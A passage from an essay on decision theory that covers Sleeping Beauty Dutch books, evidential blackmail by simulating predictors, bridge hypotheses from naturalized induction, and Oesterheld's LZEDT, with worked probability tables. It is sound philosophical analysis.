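According to Conitzer, her mistake is to look at a biased selection of black rooms. She counts the profit from accepting in a black room when the second coin lands opposite, but not the loss from accepting in a black room when it lands grey, because she is in a white room and knows that this combination hasn't occurred. A causal thirder might add that evidential halfers make two mistakes, counting the effects of their acts too often and failing to count their awakenings when they assign probabilities. These mistakes cancel out in the original problem, but only the first remains here.

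She could deny that her choice in a white room tells her anything about black rooms if she had learned that different parts of her brain make her decisions in the two colours of room. But we can equally suppose she has learned that the colour doesn't influence her decisions. Even without that knowledge, Conitzer thinks it would be strange to see someone treat a person on her left kindly and conclude nothing about how she treats people on her right. She doesn't need to be certain that she chooses alike in both rooms to accept the bet. If q is the probability that she does, whichever way she chooses now, accepting the bet is worth 12q − 8 more to her than refusing it, so she accepts whenever q is above two thirds.

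A better defence is the one that stopped John from paying. If Beauty knows her own habits and her slips in the two rooms are independent, she would notice that refusing gains her 2, so she would not settle on accepting. But the same defence can commit her to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

Beauty also avoids the Dutch book if she settles her policy on Sunday. Accepting only Sunday's bet is worth 1. Accepting the later bets as well lowers that by 3 on average if she does so in both colours of room, and by 1.5 if she does so in just one. So an ordinary evidential Beauty would pay up to 3 on Sunday to bind herself to refusing the later bets, while under policy EDT she would refuse them without being bound. An offer to bind her comes too late once she is in a white room.

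An evidentialist might reply that losses judged ex ante don't matter to someone who never had the ex ante perspective. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues along these lines, and a comment on it adds that an agent should still turn herself into what Oesterheld calls "son of EDT", and that she needn't give up thirding to do so. The reply may work for a homeowner who had never heard of the predictor before its letter arrived, but it doesn't work for Beauty, who was there on Sunday, knew about every bet and paid 20 for the first.

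The problem also doesn't depend on her losing her memory. Conitzer replaces her with two psychological twins who share a bank account and can't communicate. One wakes whenever the original Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in a black one. The twins lose the same 2. It is less clear that this makes them irrational, since groups of rational people often do badly together. But in the usual examples, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, that happens because people want different things, and the twins want the same thing. Conitzer concedes that the argument doesn't cover cases where an act is evidence about a lesion or a demon's prediction, so evidentialists might defend their theory only in those cases, although he isn't sure they could do this coherently.

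### The letter inside a simulation

If the predictor forecasts by simulation, however, the letter case also involves copies. Treutlein (2017) argues in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that when someone simulates us to predict what we will do, we can't know whether we are the simulation, because the simulation wouldn't serve its purpose if we could tell the difference. Treutlein thinks this makes the advice of decision theories "more updateless", because an agent who doesn't know whether she is the simulation has to reason more impartially.

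Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues give a realistic example in which developers test an AI agent in simulation to check that it will behave well in the real world. The agent then has to act there without knowing how it acted in the test.

We can test Treutlein's argument with the homeowner. Suppose the chance of termites is 1 per cent and the predictor never errs. Before deciding whether to send the letter, it *always* simulates her reading it, whether or not she has termites. Suppose too that the simulated homeowner cares about what happens to the real one. The number of times someone reads the letter then depends on her policy:

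| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | 1 reading, in the simulation | 2 readings |
| She would refuse | 2 readings | 1 reading, in the simulation |

Under halfing, the letter tells her nothing. Someone reads it at least once in all four cases, so the chance of termites stays at 1 per cent whatever she does. Under thirding, it is

- 0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 2) = 0.50 per cent if she pays
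- 0.01 × 2 / (0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 1) = 1.98 per cent if she refuses

The expected losses below are those of the real homeowner, who hands over $1,000 only if a real letter comes.

| What an evidential reader believes | Expected loss if she pays | Expected loss if she refuses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is certainly real | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |
| She may be simulated (halfing) | $10,990 | $10,000 | Refuse |
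| She may be simulated (thirding) | $6,020 | $19,802 | Pay |

With halfing, she gets the same figures she would have calculated before any letter came. She gets the advice of policy EDT without making a commitment or ignoring any evidence, because she conditioned on the letter in the ordinary way and it wasn't informative.

Treutlein's phrase still fits the evidential thirder, whose reasoning does become *more* updateless. A reader who is sure she is real would pay any demand up to $1,000,000. The thirder would pay no more than about $14,850, but she still pays the $1,000. Her mistake, if it is one, is the double counting that got Beauty into trouble. She treats her act as settling what happens at every reading, and also treats worlds with more readings as more likely.

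The thirder's advice depends on how many simulations the predictor runs. With k simulations, there are k readings when no real letter comes and k + 1 when one does. As k grows, the extra reading matters less, and the two chances of termites move closer together. At 19 simulations they are about 0.95 and 1.05 per cent, which is just far enough apart for her to pay. At 20 or more she refuses. It would be odd for her decision to depend on how many times the predictor checked a forecast that is perfect anyway.

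The choice also depends on whom the simulated reader cares about. Even an evidential halfer pays if she cares only about herself and can't lose anything inside the simulation. If she is a payer, there is a 49.5 per cent chance that she is real and about to lose $1,000, for an expected loss of $495. If she is a refuser, there is a 0.5 per cent chance that she is real and has termites, for an expected loss of $5,000. So under this argument, an evidential agent refuses only if she is a halfer and cares unselfishly about a person who may not be her.

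It also requires the predictor to simulate her in enough detail that the simulation contains someone she might be. A predictor who only knows her character or has read her DNA may give her no reason to doubt that she is real. Whether a rougher forecast could count as a copy of her is part of the problem of naturalized induction. If she can be certain that she is real, the top row of the table describes her situation again.

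A causal reader refuses whichever rule she uses. If she is real, paying costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, paying may cause a real letter to be sent, but it doesn't affect the termites. The possibility of simulation matters much more to her in Newcomb's problem, where her choice inside the predictor's simulation would *cause* the opaque box to be full or empty. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* points out that in the version with two transparent boxes, one-boxing gives an agent a chance to multiply the final payoff by a thousand, even if she thinks she is unlikely to be simulated. For a causal agent who cares about the real payoff, a chance of simulation above 1 in 1,001 is enough reason to leave the visible $1,000 behind.

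### When simulation beliefs recover the best policy

This suggests that CDT might match the best ex ante policy everywhere if causal agents held the right beliefs about where they are. Cooper and colleagues explore how far this idea can go. In Newcomb's original problem, an agent who thinks it 50 per cent likely that she is in the simulation values one-boxing at $499,500 more than two-boxing. They model a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time as tossing a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box with probability 1/2. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. The agent then acts once after heads and twice after tails, like Beauty. A halfer therefore thinks there is a 1/4 chance that she is simulated, and a thirder a 1/3 chance, and both would one-box under CDT.

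Nothing requires the predictor actually to work like this. The question is whether some story about simulations would produce the same pattern, so that a causal agent could adopt beliefs to match. To show why this is difficult, Cooper and colleagues describe a harder case, in which two identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora, have robbed a bank. Each has to choose between cooperating with the other and testifying against her. Theodora chooses twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea's utilities are:

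| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora testifies at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea testifies | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea may randomise, and she thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate with some probability F(p) each time. Theodora's cooperation is always worth 3 to her and testifying is always worth 2, so a policy's value is

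V(p) = 3F(p)² + 2(1 − p)

In one version, Theodora tends to act like her sister but is less decisive, with F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Theodora would behave exactly this way if, at each awakening, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. There are then six simulations and one real Dorothea, so by thirding Dorothea should think there is a 6/7 chance that she is simulated. Her best policy is to cooperate about 88 per cent of the time, which is worth about 2.19. Since the simulations turn this into a problem with exact copies, the theorem about imperfect recall applies, and this policy is stable under CDT with thirding.

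Always testifying is also an equilibrium, though it is worth only 2.08. If all the simulations testify, a single simulation can't change the majority by cooperating, and the real Dorothea would only lose 2 by cooperating. The beliefs make CDT compatible with the best policy, but they don't ensure that a causal agent will find it.

In another version, F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1). A policy's value is then 2.3 + 0.4p, so Dorothea should always cooperate. No finite number of simulations can reproduce F exactly, because any rule that depends on a fixed number of independent choices yields a polynomial in p, and this square root isn't a polynomial. But enough simulations can approximate F as closely as one likes.

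What Cooper and colleagues prove depends on how smoothly the rest of the world varies with the agent's policy:

- If the dependence is a polynomial of the right kind, one can model it exactly with simulations. Every policy that is best ex ante is then stable under CDT with thirding.
- If it is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps, there is a series of simulation models that come ever closer to it. Some stable policies of these models approach the best policies of the original problem.
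- If it is differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope everywhere, one can choose simulations that match the slope at the agent's actual policy. One can also do without simulations and assign self-locating beliefs directly, by a rule they call "Generalised Generalised Thirding". Either way, the best ex ante policies are stable under CDT.

They also show that the method has limits. In some problems where the dependence has sudden jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes CDT compatible with the best policy. The results also require choices at different times to be independent of one another once everyone's policy is fixed, and this condition can't be dropped.

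A predictor's response could jump suddenly with the agent's probability of one-boxing. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box if that probability is at least 50 per cent and leaves it empty otherwise. The best policy is to decide by tossing a fair coin, which secures the million and adds $500 on average. A predictor who could only watch simulations of the agent choosing would need infinitely many to distinguish a probability of 50 per cent from every probability just below it. Policy EDT handles this case because it compares the policies directly and doesn't need the forecast to be derived from anyone's choices.

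## Which physical processes are me: naturalized induction

The reader of the termite letter might be a simulation, depending on how detailed a forecast has to be to count as her, which EDT doesn't specify. To condition on her evidence, she has to know which physical processes in each world she thinks possible would amount to her having that evidence.

### Reasoners outside and inside their models

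The problem comes from research on how to build an AI that learns about the world. The Alignment Forum's reference page *Naturalized induction*, by Rob Bensinger and others, contrasts Cartesian reasoners with naturalized ones. A Cartesian reasoner assumes a strict boundary between itself and its environment, much as Descartes separated mind from body. A naturalized reasoner treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as parts of the physical world it reasons about.

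The usual idealised example of Cartesian reasoning is Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program whose output matches the data so far, and gives more weight to shorter programs. No physical machine could carry this out. AIXI is an idealised agent that uses the same method while sending actions to an unknown program and receiving observations back. AIXI itself is never part of that program, so it can't represent the possibility that an anvil will fall on its hardware and end its calculations. One of Bensinger's readers imagined such an agent looking for more computing power and destroying itself by reprogramming its own hardware, without recognising it as its own.

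A Cartesian can accept that her thoughts exist in the same world as physical things. In the discussion of *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) says her mistake is to think that nobody could redescribe those thoughts in physical terms. Another reader objected that even a traditional AI could treat "hit by an anvil" as a state in which it gets no more reward. Bensinger replied that the agent needs to know everything useful about the physical conditions its computations depend on, and that knowing when it will die is only part of this. The reader still doubted that the difference was so fundamental, since people start out as intuitive dualists and then learn that drugs and head injuries change how they think.

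Even an agent that accepts it is physical has to connect physics with what it observes. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, which grew out of Yudkowsky's ideas, Bensinger describes a simple agent called Cai that sees four patches of colour at a time. Cai supposes that its world is a grid of black, white and grey tiles that change according to fixed laws. It takes itself to be the middle tile, and each patch of colour to show one of the four tiles next to it. Two hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen:

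- Black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. The laws by which tiles change have several exceptions.
- The colours correspond in the same way, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan. The laws are then very simple. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes.

The first hypothesis has a simpler bridge, and the second has simpler physics. They predict different colours later on, so Cai has to weigh the two kinds of simplicity against each other. If Cai allowed bridges of any complexity, it could believe that the universe is a single apricot whose atoms each correspond to some elaborate experience. If it insisted on an extremely simple bridge, it would have to conclude that the world contains only things shaped like its own experiences.

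Bensinger thinks an agent should treat bridges as hypotheses that it can doubt and revise. A single bridge fixed by an AI's designers could be wrong, because they aren't certain how its observations arise from physics and its hardware may change. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* describes two problems with such hypotheses. Someone has to decide how heavily to penalise a complicated bridge compared with complicated physics, and a bridge that works for one brain may fail to predict what happens when its owner extends her visual cortex onto new hardware. A reader answered that anyone who believes in a physical world needs some way of getting from it to her perceptions.

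### The worlds EDT has to discard

Oesterheld brought the problem into decision theory. In his example, an agent starts with five equally likely worlds and then makes an observation, o. She rules out two worlds because they contain no agents and a third because none of its agents observes o. The remaining two worlds now have a probability of one half each. Each contains exactly one agent who observes o, and that agent does a in the first world and b in the second. She must therefore be in the first world if she does a and in the second if she does b, so under EDT she performs the act that goes with the world she would rather live in.

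To put this generally, let B(w, e, a) be 1 if world w contains a process that counts as her having evidence e and doing a, and 0 if it doesn't. With halfing, which ignores how many such processes there are, the probability that EDT needs is

P(w | a, e) = P₀(w) · B(w, e, a) / Σ_v P₀(v) · B(v, e, a)

The bridge is the rule that supplies B. Hardly anyone would disagree about B for a world that contains only rocks, but B is much harder to specify for a world containing something that resembles her in some ways and not in others. Her evidence consists of things like numbers and colours, while a world model describes things like atoms, and neither includes a rule for matching the two.

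### Two cases with buttons

Oesterheld uses two cases to show how much can depend on the bridge. In One Button Per Agent, two similar agents with the same values are in separate rooms, each with a button. Pressing the first agent's button creates 1 unit of utility, while pressing the second's destroys 50. You know that the first agent is an instance of you, but you may not know whether the second is similar enough to be one too.

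An evidential agent doesn't need to know whether the second agent is her. If the two are so alike that they always do the same thing, pressing means that both press, which gives 1 − 50 = −49, so she doesn't press even if she is sure that the second agent is someone else. The agents don't have to be very alike, either. If her pressing raises by c the probability that the other agent presses, then pressing is worth 1 − 50c more than not pressing, and she refrains whenever c is above 0.02.

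A causal agent does need the bridge. If the second agent isn't her, the only effect of pressing is to create 1 unit, so she presses. If she is equally likely to be either agent, the expected effect of pressing is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 50 = −24.5, so she refrains. Oesterheld points out that this is essentially Newcomb's problem, with pressing in place of two-boxing. A causal agent one-boxes there only if she thinks she may be inside the predictor's simulation.

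One Button Per World puts the two agents in different possible worlds, only one of which is actual. Pressing the button creates 1 unit in world 1 and destroys 50 in world 2. Suppose the worlds start out equally likely and the agents respond alike. An evidential agent knows that the agent in world 1 is an instance of her. If the agent in world 2 is too, she can't rule out either world, and pressing has an expected value of −24.5. If not, world 2 contains nobody with her evidence, so she concludes that world 1 is actual and that pressing will safely gain 1 unit.

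One reader wondered whether Oesterheld meant only that she isn't *in* world 2, which might still exist. Oesterheld confirmed that he meant the stronger claim that only one of the worlds is actual, so if she is in world 1, world 2 doesn't exist.

| How much better pressing is than refraining | Both agents count as her | Only the first agent counts |
|---|---|---|
| One Button Per Agent, EDT | −49 | −49 |
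| One Button Per Agent, CDT | −24.5 | +1 |
| One Button Per World, EDT | −24.5 | +1 |
| One Button Per World, CDT | −24.5 | +1 |

The evidential agent can use correlation instead of a bridge only when the other agent is in the same world. Once she has concluded that world 2 isn't actual, she has no one to be correlated with.

### Being unsure of the bridge

She could take Bensinger's advice and give each bridge a probability. Suppose that, before she considers any evidence, she gives a probability of b to the generous bridge, on which the agent in world 2 counts as her. Her evidence then rules out only one combination, in which world 2 is actual and the agent there isn't her. The chance of world 2 becomes b/(1 + b), and pressing is worth

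(1 − 50b) / (1 + b)

So she should press only if b is below 2 per cent.

This seems suitably cautious, but it makes any observation support generous bridges over strict ones. Suppose b is one half. Under the generous bridge, somebody was certain to have her evidence, while under the strict one the chance was only one half. Conditioning on her evidence therefore raises the probability of the generous bridge to two thirds. A bridge on which every piece of matter has every experience gains the most support. She needs an independent reason to give that bridge a low prior probability, and a complexity penalty may not provide one, since the bridge is very simple.

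In the letter case, the same uncertainty has the opposite effect. Suppose the predictor never errs and always models the homeowner reading the letter before deciding whether to send it. The chance of termites is 1 per cent, and the homeowner uses halfing and cares about the real house. Let b now be her initial probability that the predictor's model counts as her.

| Initial probability that the model counts as her | Expected loss if she pays | Expected loss if she refuses | Verdict |
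|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |
| 50% | $6,020 | $19,802 | Pay |
| 90% | $10,000 | $11,099 | Pay |
| 100% | $10,990 | $10,000 | Refuse |

The homeowner refuses to pay only if b, the chance that the model is her, is above about 95 per cent, because on the strict bridge, where the model isn't her, refusing means that she certainly has termites. The agent with the button needed only a 2 per cent chance that the other agent was her to leave the button alone. In the blackmail case, an evidential agent who thinks she may be a simulation will still pay unless she is nearly certain that the forecast counts as her.

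### Is there a right answer?

Oesterheld doubts that anyone will solve the problem. He suspects there is no objective fact about whether a given physical process implements a given algorithm, because such claims seem untestable. Another participant in the debate gives the example of an AI built from gears and pulleys. We may find it useful to say that some of the gears do the AI's thinking and the rest are its surroundings, but that boundary seems to be part of our description rather than part of the machine.

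A more practical bridge would count a process as implementing an algorithm to the extent that its results correlate with the algorithm's output. Oesterheld thinks this is a step in the right direction but doesn't solve the problem. Merge sort orders a list by combining shorter sorted lists, while insertion sort puts items into place one at a time. They always give the same result, but if sorting felt like anything, the two would presumably feel different. He adds that how far one process implements another can't be expressed as a single number, because the ways in which two processes can vary together are too complicated.

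A reader argued from these doubts that if there is no fact about whether an algorithm exists, there is no fact about whether an agent does, and so no objectively correct decision theory. Oesterheld agreed that the problem implies some relativism about decision theories. He suggested that they may be like priors, axioms and ultimate goals, which people have to start from without being able to justify them. The reader answered that a starting point can be correct even if nobody can prove it. For example, the principle that a statement can't be both true and false is correct if reality works that way.

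Something can be true without a proof, but Oesterheld's worry is about testing. Cai's two hypotheses predict different colours, so Cai can find out which is better by continuing to look, whereas bridges can't be tested this way. In One Button Per World, suppose that the agent in world 2 really has the same evidence and goes through the same reasoning. If she uses the strict bridge, she wrongly concludes that she is in world 1, presses the button and destroys 50 units. The strict bridge is reasonable only if nobody in world 2 is reasoning this way, for instance because the "agent" there is a machine that looks up its responses in a table. The machine and the reasoner could behave in exactly the same way, so watching them from outside would not settle which bridge is right.

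### Why commitment comes too late

In the letter case, the homeowner could pay for a block on her account before the letter gave her any reason to pay the predictor. The agent with the button can't take a similar step. Suppose she turns herself into son of EDT before she enters the room. She then adopts the best policy given P_t, which reflects everything she has learned by then. That includes the fact that she exists and has had certain experiences, which she needed a bridge to take into account. If the bridge ruled out world 2, her best policy is to press, and if it didn't, her best policy is to refrain. She would have done the same without changing herself, so the change gains her nothing.

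Committing in advance can even make things worse. Suppose she is certain at nine o'clock that the other agent isn't her, and adopts the policy of pressing. At ten, a neuroscientist persuades her that the resemblance is much closer than she had thought. An ordinary evidential agent who changed her mind in this way would now leave the button alone. Son of EDT still presses, unless she made her policy depend on what neuroscientists might tell her. She had no reason to do that while she was certain.

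Some agents don't get the chance to commit. For example, someone might create an AI and blackmail it immediately, before it could modify itself or resolve to do anything.

Policy EDT isn't restricted to times when the agent existed. If she evaluates policies from a standpoint with no evidence, every world is still possible, so she needs no bridge to rule any out. But she still has to work out P₀(w | π), the probability of each world given her policy, and it is unclear what it would mean for her to have a policy in a world that doesn't contain her.

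### A reasoner in every world

Oesterheld's remedy is for the agent to add a non-physical reasoner to every world model, so that each world contains something the policy can belong to. This reasoner is causally separate from everything else in the model, and the agent pretends to be certain that she is that reasoner. Oesterheld calls it an l-zombie, or logical zombie, which is Fallenstein's term for a person described by a program that nobody ever runs.

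Oesterheld calls the resulting theory LZEDT. If z is the non-physical reasoner, the value of an act is

V_z(a) = Σ_w P₀(w | z responds to e with a) · u(w)

The term B has disappeared. Since z is in every world, we no longer rule out worlds for lacking a suitable agent. A world of bare rock can keep a high probability, but nothing in it correlates with z's choice, so it adds the same amount to the value of every act. Worlds affect the decision only if they contain things that tend to do as z does. This is the practical bridge again, except that we no longer have to specify who has which experiences.

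In One Button Per Agent, an LZEDT agent refrains, because both physical agents would do as z does. In the letter case, the homeowner refuses, as she would under policy EDT. She doesn't need to know whether the predictor simulated her in detail or only consulted a file about her, as long as the forecast correlates equally well with what she does either way. Armstrong has argued that it shouldn't matter whether a predictor merely predicts you or simulates you in such detail that you might be the simulation. LZEDT also needs no separate rule for self-locating belief, and Oesterheld notes that it behaves like Armstrong's anthropic decision theory.

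LZEDT is updateless without requiring anyone to bind or change herself, so it also recommends paying Omega after tails. An LZEDT agent doesn't update even on her own existence, whereas a son of EDT agent updates on everything she knew when she changed.

This matters in One Button Per World. World 2 never drops out, so its probability stays at one half, and if c is how much more likely the agent there is to press when z does, then pressing is worth

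½ × (1 − 50c)

Oesterheld writes that an LZEDT agent never presses, even if world 2 very obviously contains no implementation of the theory. On these figures, that is right if c is above 2 per cent. If nothing in world 2 followed z's choice, pressing would be worth 0.5. But suppose world 2 contains the machine with the table, whose entries always match the agent's choices. She can see that she isn't a machine looking things up in a table, so she has excellent evidence that world 2 isn't actual, but she still gives up a certain gain to protect it.

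Oesterheld says that this does not rest on the view that non-actual worlds deserve moral consideration, or on the claim that people secretly are l-zombies. The l-zombie is a useful fiction, which leaves open whether a fiction can justify giving something up. A writer sympathetic to related theories argues that an agent who reasons like this must treat it as an open question whether her experiences are happening at all, because updating on them even slightly would make her more willing to pay a blackmailer. The writer thinks such reasoning makes sense only given certain metaphysical claims, but believes that something close to them is true and asks only that defenders of these theories state them openly. One reader replied that the agent can be quite sure she exists and still not use that belief to choose her policy. Similarly, a causal agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin knows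 that the twin will do as she does but leaves this out of her calculation.

The reply shows that the theory is consistent. But someone in world 1 who knows that world 2 doesn't exist still needs a reason to give up a unit of utility for its sake, and having pretended not to know this is not a very good reason. Oesterheld's own defence of updateless choice doesn't provide a better one, because he thinks prior commitment best justifies such choices, and nobody can commit to anything before she exists.

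He has doubts about the remedy himself, because it maps the agent onto fictions instead of the physical processes that really are her. He says this makes it, in a way, a very wrong answer to the original question. He wonders whether it would be more reasonable to keep ordinary EDT and use a generous bridge, which counts anything that could be the agent as her. With halfing, a bridge generous enough to find her in every world would discard no worlds, so it would give much the same advice as the fiction. However, she would then have to believe that she might really be the machine with the table, or even a rock.

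CDT can't use the remedy, because an l-zombie has no effects, so a CDT agent who pretended to be one would be indifferent between all her acts. One could avoid this by redefining causation so that the l-zombie "logically causes" the choices of its physical counterparts. Oesterheld says most people at MIRI favoured this approach in 2017. The remedy also doesn't help with EDT's other technical difficulties. For example, an LZEDT agent who is certain that z will take the $5 note still has no way to work out what would follow if z took the $10 note.

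### A coin that decides what she will choose

Oesterheld also finds it unclear what LZEDT recommends in Treutlein's Coin Flip Creation problem. Omega offers you the two boxes from Newcomb's problem and tells you that it created you after tossing a coin. If the coin landed heads, Omega made you someone who would take only the opaque box in this situation, and put the million in it. If it landed tails, Omega made you someone who would take both boxes, and left the opaque box empty.

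EDT recommends taking one box, since you get $1,000,000 if you take one and $1,000 if you take both. Treutlein thinks this is correct. In terms of bridges, no tails world contains anyone in your position who takes one box, so taking one box rules out tails. Policy EDT also recommends one-boxing, because a policy of one-boxing is evidence of heads from any standpoint, just as a policy of petting kittens was evidence of the gene. Binding yourself to take one box would be further evidence of the same kind and would gain you nothing.

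For an l-zombie, the choice may not matter, because what an abstract reasoner concludes is presumably no evidence of how a coin landed. If so, a one-boxer with $1,000,000 and a two-boxer with $1,000 are equally likely whichever option z chooses, and both options are worth $500,500.

A critic of the example gets the same average by imagining three teachers who each teach a different decision theory to two of Omega's children, one created after heads and the other after tails. In every pair, one child takes one box and gets the million, and the other takes both boxes and gets $1,000, so no theory makes its pupils richer than the others do. Another critic concludes that this isn't a decision problem, because the coin determines both what the agent does and what she gets. A third observes that we can normally imagine an agent asking for advice and following it, but Omega built these agents to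 do what the coin decided regardless of any advice.

Treutlein replies that physics determines everyone's choices, including those of people in Newcomb's original problem. Omega could have made the tails people find the argument for two-boxing convincing, and then they would feel as free as anyone else. This is a good answer to the complaint that the agents have no choice, but it doesn't deal with the three teachers. A teacher who persuaded children to take one box would make them richer in Newcomb's problem, provided the predictor could foresee the effect of the lessons, but the same lessons would make no difference to anyone's wealth in Coin Flip Creation.

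In a second version, Omega tosses the coin and creates you as before, but then simulates your choice and fills the box according to the result. Treutlein expects updateless theories to recommend both boxes in the first version and probably one box in the second. He finds this curious, because each choice comes with the same payoff in both versions. The difference is even odder because the simulation only repeats what the coin had already determined.

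Treutlein also imagines that the toss is a quantum event and that both results happen, in equally real branches of the universe. Half of the people Omega creates then take one box, whatever anyone decides. An evidential agent who cares equally about all of them is indifferent. One who cares only about herself takes one box, but only for the good news that she is among the lucky half.

### Which computations count?

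Dai replied to Oesterheld that the original updateless decision theory already avoided bridges, and more simply. An agent that follows it only considers what would happen if its own program S returned a given output, so it doesn't need to locate itself in a world first or use an imaginary companion. Dai asked what LZEDT could do that the older theory couldn't.

Oesterheld didn't claim any such advantage. He regards LZEDT as equivalent to the most natural evidential theory of this kind, but he came to it while looking for a way to avoid bridges, whereas other people on LessWrong had given up EDT mainly because of cases like the smoking lesion, which he doesn't think refute it. A comment on Coin Flip Creation describes updateless decision theory in nearly the same terms as his remedy. In that description, the agent is an abstract process that belongs to no world, so nobody can stop it by dropping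 an anvil on its head, and a world contains it only to the extent that something there runs its program or reasons about it.

Dai seems to be right that the extra reasoner is unnecessary, but the agent still needs something like the bridge. A world of atoms contains no line of code that calls S by name, so the agent has to work out which physical events depend on what S returns. If it counts only exact copies of its program, it will ignore a copy that differs by one irrelevant character. If it also counts looser copies, someone has to specify how similar they must be. A commenter in the recent debate about metaphysics calls this an unsolved problem for functional decision theory, and adds that without a solution, an agent using the theory can reliably cooperate only with exact copies of itself.

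Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published a formal approach called infra-Bayesian physicalism in 2021, which Kosoy explains in episode 14 of the interview podcast AXRP (2022). Each of the agent's hypotheses covers both physics and the results of computations. Roughly, a program is running in a universe if the universe's physical state would have been different had the program given a different result. The agent can then use its hypothesis about the universe to work out where its own program is running, without a separate bridge hypothesis. One could also apply this sort of test to a program's intermediate steps, which would distinguish merge sort from insertion sort even though both give the same result.

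Another suggestion is that a system carries out whichever computations model it surprisingly well for the amount of information they use. This would rule out elaborate experiences in the apricot. A bridge from its atoms to such an experience has to specify every detail of the experience, so the apricot itself explains none of them. But how well a computation models a system is a matter of degree, and an agent who wants to know whether a world contains her needs a yes-or-no answer.

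Suppose the letter-writer has a short file that predicts extremely well whether the homeowner would pay, but predicts nothing else about her. That is enough for policy EDT and LZEDT, which need only a forecast that correlates with her choice. If she follows ordinary EDT, she has to ask as she reads the letter whether she could *be* what is in the file. She plainly couldn't, so she concludes that the letter is real and pays.
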